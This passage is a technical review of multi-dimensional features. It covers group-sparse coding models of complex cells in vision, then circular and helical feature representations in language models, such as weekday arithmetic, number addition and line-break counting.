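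*Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* trained a sparse coding network, a linear network and an autoencoder without competition between units on a million image patches, and all three learned oriented atoms. Units in the sparse coding network, which do compete, responded more selectively to particular orientations than units in the other two. Some neurons in monkeys are also more selective than a network without competition can explain. But in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, most learned atoms were sharply selective, whereas neurons in macaques ranged fairly evenly from sharp to broad selectivity.

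A model can also keep oriented atoms and account for shared contrast. Eichhorn and colleagues describe preliminary work in which combining divisive normalisation with oriented filters gave an improvement of about 10%, and normalisation alone did only 2% worse.

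## Image features that need more than one dimension

Two coefficients can grow and shrink together because they share a contrast. They can also do so because a single cause needs both of them. The simplest example is a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness follows a cosine. If $q$ is the position across the stripes, $k$ sets their width, and the phase $\theta$ measures how far the pattern has shifted, then

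$$\cos(kq-\theta) = \cos\theta\,\cos(kq) + \sin\theta\,\sin(kq)$$

The patterns $\cos(kq)$ and $\sin(kq)$ do not change when the grating moves, so they can serve as atoms, with coefficients $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Shifting the grating by a full cycle moves the pair of coefficients once around a circle. The two atoms are a quarter cycle apart, and vision researchers call them a quadrature pair.

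With four pixels to a cycle, the atoms are $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$. Moving the grating by one pixel changes its coefficients from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. Moving it by half a pixel gives 0.71 of each atom, and the image is $(0.71,0.71,-0.71,-0.71)$. No two of these three images are multiples of each other, so the grating is not a one-dimensional feature. If its contrast $r$ also varies, the coefficients $r\cos\theta$ and $r\sin\theta$ can fall anywhere in the plane. The length of the coefficient vector gives the contrast, and its direction gives the position.

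A plane can contain all shifts of a pattern only if the pattern has a single stripe width, and an edge combines many widths. For the pattern $\cos(kq)+\cos(3kq)$, a shift that changes the phase of the wide stripes by $\theta$ changes the phase of the narrow ones by $3\theta$, so the image traces a closed curve that spans four dimensions instead of two. A pair of Gabor atoms also covers only a small region, so other atoms are needed to represent an edge once it moves out of that region.

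### A penalty on the length of the pair

In standard sparse coding, each coefficient has its own penalty. With the penalty $|s|$, a grating of contrast 1 and phase $\theta$ has a total penalty of $|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|$, which is 1 at 0° and 1.41 at 45°. The code therefore favours phases that match one of the atoms, although the grating is equally simple in every position.

This also distorts the phase. Suppose the two atoms are perpendicular and have length one, and $\lambda = 0.3$. The best code moves each coefficient 0.3 towards zero, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than 0.3. A grating with a phase of 30° should have coefficients of 0.87 and 0.50, but it gets 0.57 and 0.20, which correspond to a phase of 19°. Every phase between 0° and 17° comes out as 0°.

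A group penalty instead depends on the length of the pair:

$$\lambda\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

This has the same value at every phase. The best code for the grating at 30° is now $(0.61, 0.35)$, which is 0.3 shorter than the true pair but still has a phase of 30°. Sparsity applies to whole planes, so few of them are active at once. Rotating the two atoms within their plane leaves every length unchanged, so the penalty can determine the plane but not the particular atoms in it.

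The group penalty corresponds to a prior with circular contours. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, note that Zetzsche and colleagues had observed such a distribution, with heavy tails, in the outputs of paired Gabor filters. Their explanation is that most image features fall between two atoms and need both. However, two Gaussian coefficients of equal variance that share a contrast multiplier also have a joint distribution with circular contours. We therefore can't tell from the distribution alone whether a pair of coefficients describes one cause that turns or two causes whose contrast varies together.

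### Independent subspace analysis

Group penalties matter to physiologists because of complex cells. Like simple cells, these neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle, but their response hardly depends on phase. The standard account, the energy model, squares the outputs of a quadrature pair of filters and adds them. For a grating that matches the pair, this gives

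$$r^2\cos^2\theta + r^2\sin^2\theta = r^2$$

The energy model takes the pair as given. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, learned groups of filters from images. Like ICA, their method, independent subspace analysis, computes each coefficient with a fixed filter, $s_i = w_i^\top x$. It divides the coefficients into pairs, triplets or larger groups $S_g$. Different groups are independent, and the probability of the coefficients within a group depends only on the group's length. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, write the log-likelihood of $T$ patches as

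$$\log L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_g G\Big(\sum_{i\in S_g}(w_i^\top x_t)^2\Big) + T\log|\det W|$$

Here $W$ is the matrix of filters, and $G$ gives the log-probability of a group from its squared length. One choice is $G(y)=-\alpha\sqrt{y}+\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Maximising the likelihood then means minimising the group penalty. With one coefficient per group, this penalty reduces to the $|s|$ penalty of ICA with a Laplacian prior.

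One can fit the model by whitening the patches and adjusting the filters step by step to raise the likelihood, while keeping the filters perpendicular and of length one. These constraints make the last term constant and fix the total energy of the coefficients in a patch, so the likelihood is higher when the energy is concentrated in a few groups.

The model does not specify what the members of a group should have in common. Even so, the lengths that Hyvärinen and Hoyer obtained were insensitive to phase and to small shifts, like the responses of complex cells. The similarity is qualitative, and many other properties of complex cells remain to be explained.

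The patch is still a sum over groups. A group's contribution can point in many directions, but it does not depend on which other groups are active.

### Overlapping neighbourhoods

Independent subspace analysis draws sharp boundaries, so two coefficients either belong to the same group or are independent. Topographic ICA places the coefficients on a grid and gives each one its own neighbourhood, which overlaps with those around it. Its approximate log-likelihood is

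$$\log L \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_j G\Big(\sum_i h(i,j)\,(w_i^\top x_t)^2\Big) + T\log|\det W|$$

where $h(i,j)$ is 1 if coefficients $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Independent subspace analysis is the special case in which the neighbourhoods are separate blocks.

For example, six coefficients can be arranged in a ring, with each neighbourhood containing a coefficient and the one on either side. When two coefficients equal 1 and the rest are 0, the lengths of the six neighbourhoods add up to 4.83 if the two are adjacent and 6 if they are on opposite sides of the ring. The likelihood is therefore higher when coefficients that are often active together lie side by side, and this produces a map.

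The model behind this formula extends the Gaussian scale mixture by giving each coefficient its own multiplier instead of a shared one. Nearby multipliers depend on some of the same hidden variables. The exact likelihood contains an integral with no practical solution, so Hyvärinen and colleagues replaced the likelihood with a lower bound. They tested the bound on artificial data generated by the model itself, with 20 components arranged in a ring. Given the true neighbourhoods, the algorithm recovered both the components and their order.

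They then fitted the model to 50,000 patches of 16×16 pixels from wildlife photographs, after reducing each patch to 160 dimensions. The atoms resembled those of ordinary ICA but formed a map. Neighbours on the map had similar positions, angles and stripe widths but very different phases, so a neighbourhood contains the components needed to build a complex cell.

To test this, Hyvärinen and colleagues summed the squared outputs in each neighbourhood and varied one property of a Gabor pattern at a time. The original patches gave unsatisfactory results, probably because there were too few atoms for the map to change smoothly, so they used patches of 32×32 pixels and a grid of 25 by 25 atoms. With this larger grid, a neighbourhood's weakest response to any phase was usually at least half its strongest, which was not true of single filters. Neighbourhoods also tolerated larger shifts than single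 filters did and were about as selective for angle. Hyvärinen and colleagues did not compare these curves with recordings from individual cells.

The model predicts that the correlation between squared coefficients falls to zero with distance on the map. On photographs, it fell but levelled off above zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues suspect that it would reach zero with much larger patches. This seems plausible, because all the atoms for a small patch are close together in the image and can share its contrast.

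### Amplitude and phase in films

Still images show which atoms are active together, but a film also shows whether activity passes smoothly from one to another. Cadieu and Olshausen, in *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies*, used this to learn pairs of atoms. They describe frame $t$ as

$$x_t = \sum_i r_i(t)\big[\cos\phi_i(t)\,a_i + \sin\phi_i(t)\,b_i\big] + \varepsilon_t$$

Each pair of atoms $a_i$ and $b_i$ has an amplitude $r_i$ and a phase $\phi_i$. The same model can treat the two atoms as the real and imaginary parts of one complex-valued atom, which is why researchers call it complex-valued sparse coding. Apart from scaling constants, the objective is

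$$E = \sum_t\Big[\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2 + \lambda_s\sum_i r_i(t) + \lambda_t\sum_i\big(r_i(t)-r_i(t-1)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the sum over pairs without the noise. The middle term is the group penalty, because $r_i$ is the length of a pair of coefficients. The last term penalizes sudden changes in amplitude. Phases carry no penalty in this first layer, so they can turn as fast as the film requires. The algorithm learns the atoms in the same way as standard sparse coding.

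Cadieu and Olshausen trained 400 pairs on 20×20-pixel patches from films of animals in grassland. The pairs became Gabor-like patterns about a quarter of a cycle apart, although the objective doesn't require this. When an edge moves under such a pair, the amplitude stays nearly constant and the phase advances. Olshausen and colleagues confirmed that amplitudes vary more slowly than the two separate coefficients.

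Phase makes motion easier to describe. If a pattern moves by one pixel per frame, the phase of a matching pair with a four-pixel cycle turns by 90° per frame, and that of a pair with an eight-pixel cycle by 45°. These steps depend on the motion but not on the phases at which the pattern started, whereas the changes in the separate coefficients depend on both. Cadieu and Olshausen therefore added a second layer,

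$$\phi_i(t)-\phi_i(t-1) = \sum_k D_{ik}\,w_k(t) + \nu_i(t)$$

in which $\nu_i$ is noise and few of the coefficients $w_k$ are active at once. This is the linear additive model again, with patterns of phase change as its atoms. It can also link the wide and narrow stripes of a single moving edge, which the first layer treats as separate features.

The 100 second-layer atoms included motion of the whole patch, motion of one part, expansion and contraction, and local warping. Cadieu and Olshausen attribute some others to fast motion that the films sampled too coarsely, and they could not interpret a few. They compare the units with neurons in MT, a motion area of the cortex, which also respond to a direction of movement regardless of the pattern. The comparison is qualitative, and they acknowledge that nobody knew whether or how the primary visual cortex represents phase. More recently, in *A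 factorization model of V1 complex cells is selectively invariant* (2025), Chuang, Yun and colleagues propose units that resemble complex cells. Each has two sub-units and separates amplitude from phase through recurrent inference.

Pairing the atoms reduces the variety of shapes in the dictionary. Olshausen and colleagues found globular fields and long ridges in ordinary dictionaries trained on still images, with up to ten times as many atoms as dimensions. Their paired dictionaries contained only Gabor-like patterns, even when four times overcomplete. They suggest that the other shapes may be unsuited to describing films smoothly. If so, complex-valued sparse coding would need some addition to account for the globular fields that physiologists have recorded.

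### Presence and appearance

In complex-valued sparse coding, the amplitude indicates both whether a feature is there and how strong its contrast is. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2009), in *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*, separate the two. Each feature $i$ has a binary variable $g_i$ for its presence and several continuous coefficients $s_{ij}$ for its appearance:

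$$x_t = \sum_i g_i(t)\sum_j s_{ij}(t)\,a_{ij} + \varepsilon_t$$

A feature's appearance includes its contrast and phase. The model resembles a spike-and-slab prior in which a group of coefficients shares one spike. It also assumes that a feature present in one frame is likely to be present in the next, and that its appearance changes smoothly.

Berkes and colleagues first describe a more general form of the model, in which a feature's appearance can lie on any curved surface and the rule for combining features can include occlusion. They could not fit that version, so they replaced the curved surfaces with flat ones and the combination rule with a sum. They say it is unclear how much a more realistic rule would change the results for small patches. Like the other models with grouped atoms, the version they fitted allows a feature to have more than one dimension but still adds features together.

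Their films came from a camera mounted on the head of a cat exploring outdoors. They took 20×20-pixel windows, reduced them to 81 dimensions, and fitted the model with variational EM, which estimates a distribution over the atoms instead of a single best set. The atoms within each group had similar positions, angles and stripe widths, but different phases. When a matching grating drifted past, the estimated probability that the feature was present rose to nearly 1 and stayed there, while the appearance coefficients oscillated.

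Physiologists distinguish simple from complex cells by dividing the oscillation in a cell's response to a drifting grating by its mean response, and they class the cell as simple if the ratio is above 1. The highest ratio for presence variables was 0.28 and the lowest for appearance coefficients was 1.45, so the ratio separates the two kinds completely. Berkes and colleagues also used published measurements of pairs of simple cells in cat cortex that were close enough together to record with one electrode. The two cells in a pair agreed closely in angle and slightly less closely in stripe width, but their phases did not agree at all. The same was true of atoms in the same group.

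This comparison with physiology is closer than those made for the earlier models, but it does not establish that the cortex works this way. The energy model also makes complex cells insensitive to phase, but its simple cells drive the complex cells and receive no feedback from them. Berkes and colleagues instead predict that stimulating a complex cell should activate the simple cells that describe the same feature. Testing this would require finding a complex cell together with its simple cells.

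They also shuffled the frames and refitted the model to test how much the results depend on temporal order. The groups still contained oriented atoms with matching angles, but their stripe widths matched much less closely, and the model fitted new film less well. After shuffling, the model can use only which atoms tend to be active in the same frame, so it can group features that merely occur together. Temporal order therefore helps separate a single changing cause from several causes that share a contrast.

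In *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014) learned subspaces by slowness, meaning smoothness over time, for natural films and for shifted, rotated and scaled images. They found that slowness and sparsity lead to substantially different receptive fields. The models of Cadieu and Olshausen and of Berkes and colleagues use both principles at once, so one can't tell from their results how much each contributes.

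### Atoms as samples of a surface

*The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) keeps ordinary sparse coding, in which each atom has its own coefficient, but treats the atoms as points sampled from a smooth surface of possible features. Neighbouring points might be edges with slightly different positions or angles. A feature between two sampled points activates both atoms, and their coefficients indicate where it lies.

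Suppose eight atoms represent points on a circle at intervals of 45°. A feature at 20° is slightly closer to the atom at 0° than to the one at 45°, so linear interpolation gives them coefficients of 0.56 and 0.44. Averaging the two atoms' positions with these weights gives $(0.87, 0.31)$, a point at about 20° but slightly inside the circle. This method uses many atoms to cover the curve and a second step to recover the continuous value from them.

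In practice, nobody supplies the positions of the atoms. The transform learns a matrix $P$ whose columns are these positions, so that $P s_t$ gives the coordinates of frame $t$. It assumes that a film follows a nearly straight path in these coordinates over short times, with each frame halfway between the frames before and after it. The fitting step therefore minimises

$$\sum_t\Big\|P s_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P s_{t-1}+P s_{t+1}\big)\Big\|^2$$

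while keeping the coordinates uncorrelated and their variances equal to 1. Without this constraint, setting $P$ to zero would be a perfect solution. With it, the solution comes from a standard eigenvector calculation. On natural films, atoms that ended up close together had similar positions and angles. This evidence concerns the geometry of image features more than the behaviour of neurons.

The patch is still a sum of atoms, so the transform handles occlusion no better than grouped atoms do. It doesn't assign atoms to fixed groups, but the researcher still has to choose how many coordinates to keep.

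### How many dimensions a group should have

A weakness of most grouped models is that the researcher chooses the group size. Cadieu and Olshausen give every feature two dimensions. Independent subspace analysis fixes the size before fitting, and topographic ICA fixes the neighbourhoods. Groups that are too small split a single cause across features. For example, groups of two would describe the pattern $\cos(kq)+\cos(3kq)$ as two features whose phases always change in the ratio 1 to 3. Groups that are too large can merge causes that share only their contrast.

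A map of image atoms depends on the chosen neighbourhood as well as the photographs. In the experiments of Hyvärinen and colleagues, stripe width strongly influenced the map when each neighbourhood was a block of 3×3 atoms, but had little influence with blocks of 5×5. With only five atoms per neighbourhood, the order was weak and the results were closer to those of ordinary ICA. On artificial data, neighbourhoods smaller than the true ones produced only patches of order, while somewhat larger ones improved the result.

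Picking the group size with the highest likelihood would not solve the problem, because large groups can fit well simply by capturing shared contrast. ICA is independent subspace analysis with groups of one, and the spherical model of Eichhorn and colleagues amounts to a single group containing every dimension of the whitened patch. The spherical model fitted photographs better than ICA did, but that doesn't imply that a patch contains one cause with dozens of dimensions.

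Berkes and colleagues estimated the size of the groups from the data. They started with 30 groups of six atoms and used a prior that shrinks an atom to zero unless it improves the description enough to justify the added complexity. With the film in its natural order, 96 of the 180 atoms were left, and most groups had two to four. With the frames shuffled, 122 were left, and most of the remaining groups had all six. The limit of six may have constrained these groups, but it hardly affected the ones learned from ordered film. This supports the view that time helps distinguish the dimensions of one feature from separate features that occur together.

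Recordings only roughly constrain the true number of dimensions. One study of complex cells in anaesthetised cats found that most were sensitive to two dimensions of the image, and a later study by the same group found a broader spread in awake macaques. A third study found between two and eight dimensions for complex cells, but it used moving stimuli with only one dimension of space, so the numbers are hard to compare. The model's estimate also depends on its assumption that surfaces are flat. A feature that traces a curve needs only one number for its position on the curve, but a flat group must include every dimension through which the curve bends.

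A model can also learn from the data which filter outputs to pool as a group. *Publications*, Hyvärinen's annotated list of his papers, includes a two-layer model from 2010 that does this by learning the weights of both layers.

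## Circular and other multi-dimensional features in language models

In image coding, we can shift a grating to see which coefficients change together. In a language model, we don't know in advance which directions form a group, so Engels and colleagues first defined statistically what it means for a feature to need several dimensions, then searched trained models for features that fit the definition.

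### When a feature splits

In this definition, a feature is a function $f$ that assigns a vector of $d_f$ numbers to some of the model's inputs, and the feature is called active on those inputs. For example, a function that maps integer tokens to their values is a one-dimensional feature, and a function that maps weekdays to points on a circle is a two-dimensional feature. The inputs have a probability distribution, so the values of $f$ do too.

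A two-dimensional feature may be nothing more than two one-dimensional features side by side. To check this, Engels and colleagues rotate and shift the vector and divide it into two parts,

$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $c$ a constant vector. The feature is reducible if some choice of $R$ and $c$ gives the parts a joint distribution of either of these forms:

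- **Separable.** The parts are independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude are their example.
- **Mixture.** On some fraction of the active inputs, $b$ is exactly zero and only $a$ varies, and the remaining inputs never produce the same values. A feature for breeds of dog is a mixture if each breed has its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift produces either form. Suppose a model places the four seasons at the corners of a square and all four are equally common. If the axes are parallel to the sides, each season corresponds to a pair of signs, and knowing one sign doesn't help predict the other. The square is therefore separable, even though its corners lie on a circle. No rotation makes the seven days of the week separable if they are equally common and lie on a circle.

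Real activations never match these forms exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min_R I(a;b)$$

Despite the name, a higher value means the feature is less separable. The square has an index of 0, and seven exact points on a circle have an index of 1.95 bits. For two-dimensional data, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information on a 40-by-40 grid.

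The mixture index is the largest share of points that a narrow band can contain:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

Here $v$ sets the band's direction, $c$ sets its position, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If half the points lie on one axis and half on another, a band along either axis contains at least half of them. For the seven weekdays, a band can contain at most two points, so the index is 0.29. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

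In the revised superposition hypothesis, each feature contributes a matrix times a low-dimensional vector. The hypothesis requires these features to be irreducible and sparse, and their subspaces to be nearly perpendicular, meaning that unit vectors from two different subspaces never have a dot product above a small number $\delta$. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the dimension $d$ of the activation vector. But the exponent they guarantee is proportional to $d/d_{\max}^2$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of dimensions a feature may have, so going from one dimension to two divides it by four. Their upper limit is far higher than this guarantee, so it is unknown how much extra dimensions actually reduce the number of subspaces that fit.

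### Searching a dictionary for circles

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues cluster the atoms of an SAE by cosine similarity. The sparsity penalty favours many atoms for each circle, so neighbouring atoms should point in similar directions. For each cluster, they rebuild the activation vectors from its atoms alone, leaving out inputs on which none of those atoms is active. They then project the resulting points onto a few principal components and test them with the two indices. On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the method recovered both circles almost exactly.

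Engels and colleagues divided roughly 25,000 atoms from one layer of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. In three of the clusters, the points formed a circle: one had the days of the week in order, another the months of the year, and the third the years of the twentieth century. They scored every cluster by multiplying its separability index by one minus its mixture index, and the weekday cluster ranked 9th, the month cluster 28th and the year cluster 15th.

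These ranks are good evidence that the indices detect something real, but Engels and colleagues had already identified the circles by looking at plots of about 500 clusters. The ranks also depend on how the indices are combined. Another scoring rule put the months at 105th and the other two at 8th and 12th.

In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues grouped a dictionary of 65,536 atoms into about 2,700 clusters and inspected roughly 2,000 by hand. They found the weekday and month circles again, but no other feature that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. They do not know why. Such features may be rare, hard to interpret or spread over more than two dimensions, or the clustering, which groups atoms with similar directions, may miss them. Bhalla and colleagues give some support to the last explanation. They searched by joint activity and concluded that similar directions may not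 be enough to identify a manifold. So the small number of circles doesn't tell us how common multi-dimensional features are.

### Weekday and month arithmetic

The two indices measure only how values are distributed, so Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every weekday and every interval from one to seven days, and similar prompts for months. The table shows how many prompts each model answered correctly and the score expected from guessing.

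| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

Mistral and Llama failed when Engels and colleagues posed the same kind of problem in plain numbers, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7. The models' ability to solve these problems therefore seems to depend on the calendar words.

For the causal test, Engels and colleagues first fitted a circular probe to the activations $x$ at the weekday token. They reduced each $x$ to its top five principal components with a matrix $W$, then found the matrix $P$ that best maps the result to the point for weekday $\alpha$ on a circle:

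$$PWx \approx \mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\big)$$

They then replaced the activation with one that has a different weekday $\alpha'$ on the circle and is average in every other respect. If $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all prompts and $P^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, which turns a point in the plane back into five components, the new activation is

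$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\big)$$

Averaging the rest matters because the model may store the weekday in several places, and an unchanged copy could counteract the new value.

In the early layers, this intervention shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt containing the other weekday, so two numbers are nearly enough to represent the day. It usually worked better than replacing the top five principal components, but that comparison is less informative because Engels and colleagues left the remaining components unchanged, and those could still encode the old day.

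The probe uses the correct weekdays as labels, so it could in principle pick out a circle that is absent from the SAE's features. To check this, Engels and colleagues repeated the test with the plane they had found by clustering SAE atoms in layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the score of the original answer minus that of the intended one, so a more negative value means a stronger effect. The probe gave −2.58 and the SAE plane −2.01. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the probe's effect vanished (0.03), while the SAE plane still gave −2.32. This suggests that the SAE plane was more stable than the probe's.

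They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and concluded from Mistral's answers that the angle encodes the day. These tests show that the plane affects the model's answers, but not whether points between two weekdays represent anything in the model.

The top principal components at the last token of the prompt show no circle for the answer, the day the model is about to name. But when Engels and colleagues used regression to remove everything that the starting day and the interval each explained separately, the remainder in layer 25 of Mistral formed a clear circle ordered by the answer. The effects of the starting day and the interval had hidden this circle, so searching principal components by eye could miss many others.

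### A helix for numbers

Whole numbers are a harder case because they have an order as well as repeating digits. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three open models add two numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of these problems, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 98.0%.

They passed the numbers from 0 to 360 through GPT-J and looked for patterns that repeat as the number increases. The strongest short patterns had periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose almost in a straight line. They combined the two findings in a generalised helix, which models the activation for number $n$ as a matrix $C$ times the vector

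$$B(n) = \Big(n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big)$$

The numbers 27 and 37 have the same last digit, so they share a point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. But they are 36° apart on the circle with period 100 and have different positions on the line. The period of 100 is less certain than the others, because Kantamneni and Tegmark chose it partly on the assumption that base-10 numbers should have such a period.

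To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the one the helix predicts for the right number. This raised the score of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true activation, 6.13 for the same number of principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

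The helix fitted some other tasks less well. Principal components did better on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving $x - a = 0$. For multiplication, principal components scored 6.65 and the helix scored 5.16. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the representation of numbers may have further structure that isn't needed for addition.

They propose that language models add numbers with the Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition. The algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, like turning a clock hand. In GPT-J, attention heads (components that move information between tokens) first copy both helices to the last token. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and blocks in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the score of the answer.

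One step in this account is missing. Rotating by an angle requires products, as in

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J computes them. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models, so Llama may combine this method with others.

In the helix, whether a feature counts as irreducible also depends on which components it includes. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, whether a number is even is independent of its remainder after division by 5, so a feature containing only the components with periods 2 and 5 would be separable if they occupy perpendicular directions. The circle with period 10 determines both properties, so if the feature also includes that circle, neither component is independent of the rest.

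### Counting characters on a line

Line breaks are more common in ordinary text than weekday arithmetic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens of varying length, not an image of the page, so it has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains.

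Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe could predict the character count from an early layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This doesn't show that the count lies along one direction, because a probe can also succeed by reading a curve's projection onto a line. When they averaged the activations for each of the 150 counts, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Ten atoms from a dictionary of 10 million, each active over a range of counts, were enough to reconstruct the curve closely.

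Removing the six dimensions from an early layer greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues also took a prompt in which the next word, "aluminum", did not fit on a line that already contained 42 characters. They could change whether the model broke the line by subtracting the average activation for 42 and adding the average for a different count.

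The curve also makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two tokens by multiplying their activations by weight matrices and taking a dot product. In a simplified version with a single circle, let each character correspond to 2°, so that count $i$ has angle $2i$ and width $k$ has angle $2k$. If the head rotates the count by another 10°, the dot product is

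$$\cos(2i + 10^\circ - 2k)$$

which is largest when $k = i + 5$. The head therefore responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the width. With one dimension, the head could only multiply the two numbers. A count of 45 would then give 2,250 for a width of 50, where the line is nearly full, and 4,500 for a width of 100, where more than half of it is empty.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that perform this kind of rotation. Before the rotation, the directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but afterward the similarity was close to 1 for widths slightly above the count. One head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together covered the whole range.

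In the last step, the model adds the vector for the number of characters remaining to the vector for the length of the next word. Late in the model, these vectors lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary in their sum separates the words that fit from those that don't. The model therefore applies a linear rule to curved features, which is compatible with the revised superposition hypothesis.

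This is the most complete of the language-model cases because Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model uses the curve. But they knew which quantity to look for, and they acknowledge that the approach takes a lot of researcher time and becomes difficult for concepts without an obvious numerical scale.

### Curve detectors in a vision network

The angle of an edge or curve is also circular, and the image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to this angle. According to the Distill article *Curve Detectors*, each of these neurons responds most strongly to one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from it, and together they cover all orientations.

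In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton applied SAEs to the network's early layers and tested the SAE latents on artificial curves with many orientations and radii. Some latents matched known neurons. Others responded to orientations that no known neuron detected, so the latents covered the circle of orientations more completely than the neurons did.

One would expect this if the network represents orientation as a continuous circular feature. But the evidence is indirect, because a set of separate detectors could also cover every orientation without their directions forming a simple curve. Gurnee and colleagues report geometric evidence from Gorton, who observed a rippled curve in these features, as Olah had predicted.

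### Why the curves form and ripple

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots Mistral's weekday and month features in three dimensions. The features form loops that also rise and fall along the third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot hides.

Modell and colleagues explain such bends by what later layers can compute. Much of what a layer computes is weighted sums of its input, so it helps if many functions of a concept can be computed this way. Suppose a layer has to respond to Monday, Wednesday and Friday but not to the other days. If the seven days lie on a flat circle, a weighted sum with a threshold cannot do this, because a straight line can only separate a run of consecutive days from the rest. Adding a third coordinate that rises and falls three times around the circle makes it possible. If $k$ is the number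 of days after Monday, the coordinate $\cos(6\pi(k-2)/7)$ is at least 0.62 on the three chosen days and negative on the other four.

They also propose a relation between the curve and the concept. They assume that each value of the concept has its own direction, that the direction changes continuously with the value, and that the cosine similarity of two nearby values depends only on the distance $d$ between them, as $g(d^2)$. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$,

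$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

because $g(0) = 1$. A small step in the concept therefore always produces a step of proportional length along the curve. Adding up the steps shows that distances measured along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept, however much the curve bends. In GPT-2, the order of the twentieth-century years along their curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order. This supports the continuous correspondence, though order alone doesn't test the claim about distances.

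Gurnee and colleagues attribute the ripples to a shortage of dimensions. Neighbouring counts need similar vectors and distant counts need unrelated ones, which would be easy to arrange with 150 dimensions. On a single ray, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to be distinguishable despite noise, so the largest count would need an enormous vector. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise, but the similarity between two counts can no longer fall to zero and stay there as the counts get further apart.

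To see why, place the values on a circle and use five dimensions, one constant and two pairs that turn once and twice around the circle. With equal weights, the cosine similarity of two values separated by an angle $\Delta$ is

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta}{5}$$

The similarity falls from 1 at 0° to 0 at 72° and −0.25 at 108°, then rises to 0.2 at 180°. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound in the real character-count vectors and in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its neighbours and repelled the rest. The ripples can therefore arise without serving a purpose, although later layers could still use them.

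According to Bhalla and colleagues, Karkada and colleagues (2026) trace curved representations to symmetries in the statistics of the training data, whereas neither explanation above requires the data to have any particular form. For example, if how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the table of these frequencies has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. Even without calendar arithmetic, a method that compresses the table into its leading non-constant pair of eigenvectors will usually arrange the months in a loop, and the loop follows the calendar if the slowest waves dominate.

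These accounts are compatible, since the loop could come from the data while its bends come from limited space and later computations. Bhalla and colleagues call the use of the word "manifold" partly convention and "partly hope", because they have observed curved, low-dimensional structures but have not shown that these meet the strict mathematical definition.

### Circles without arithmetic

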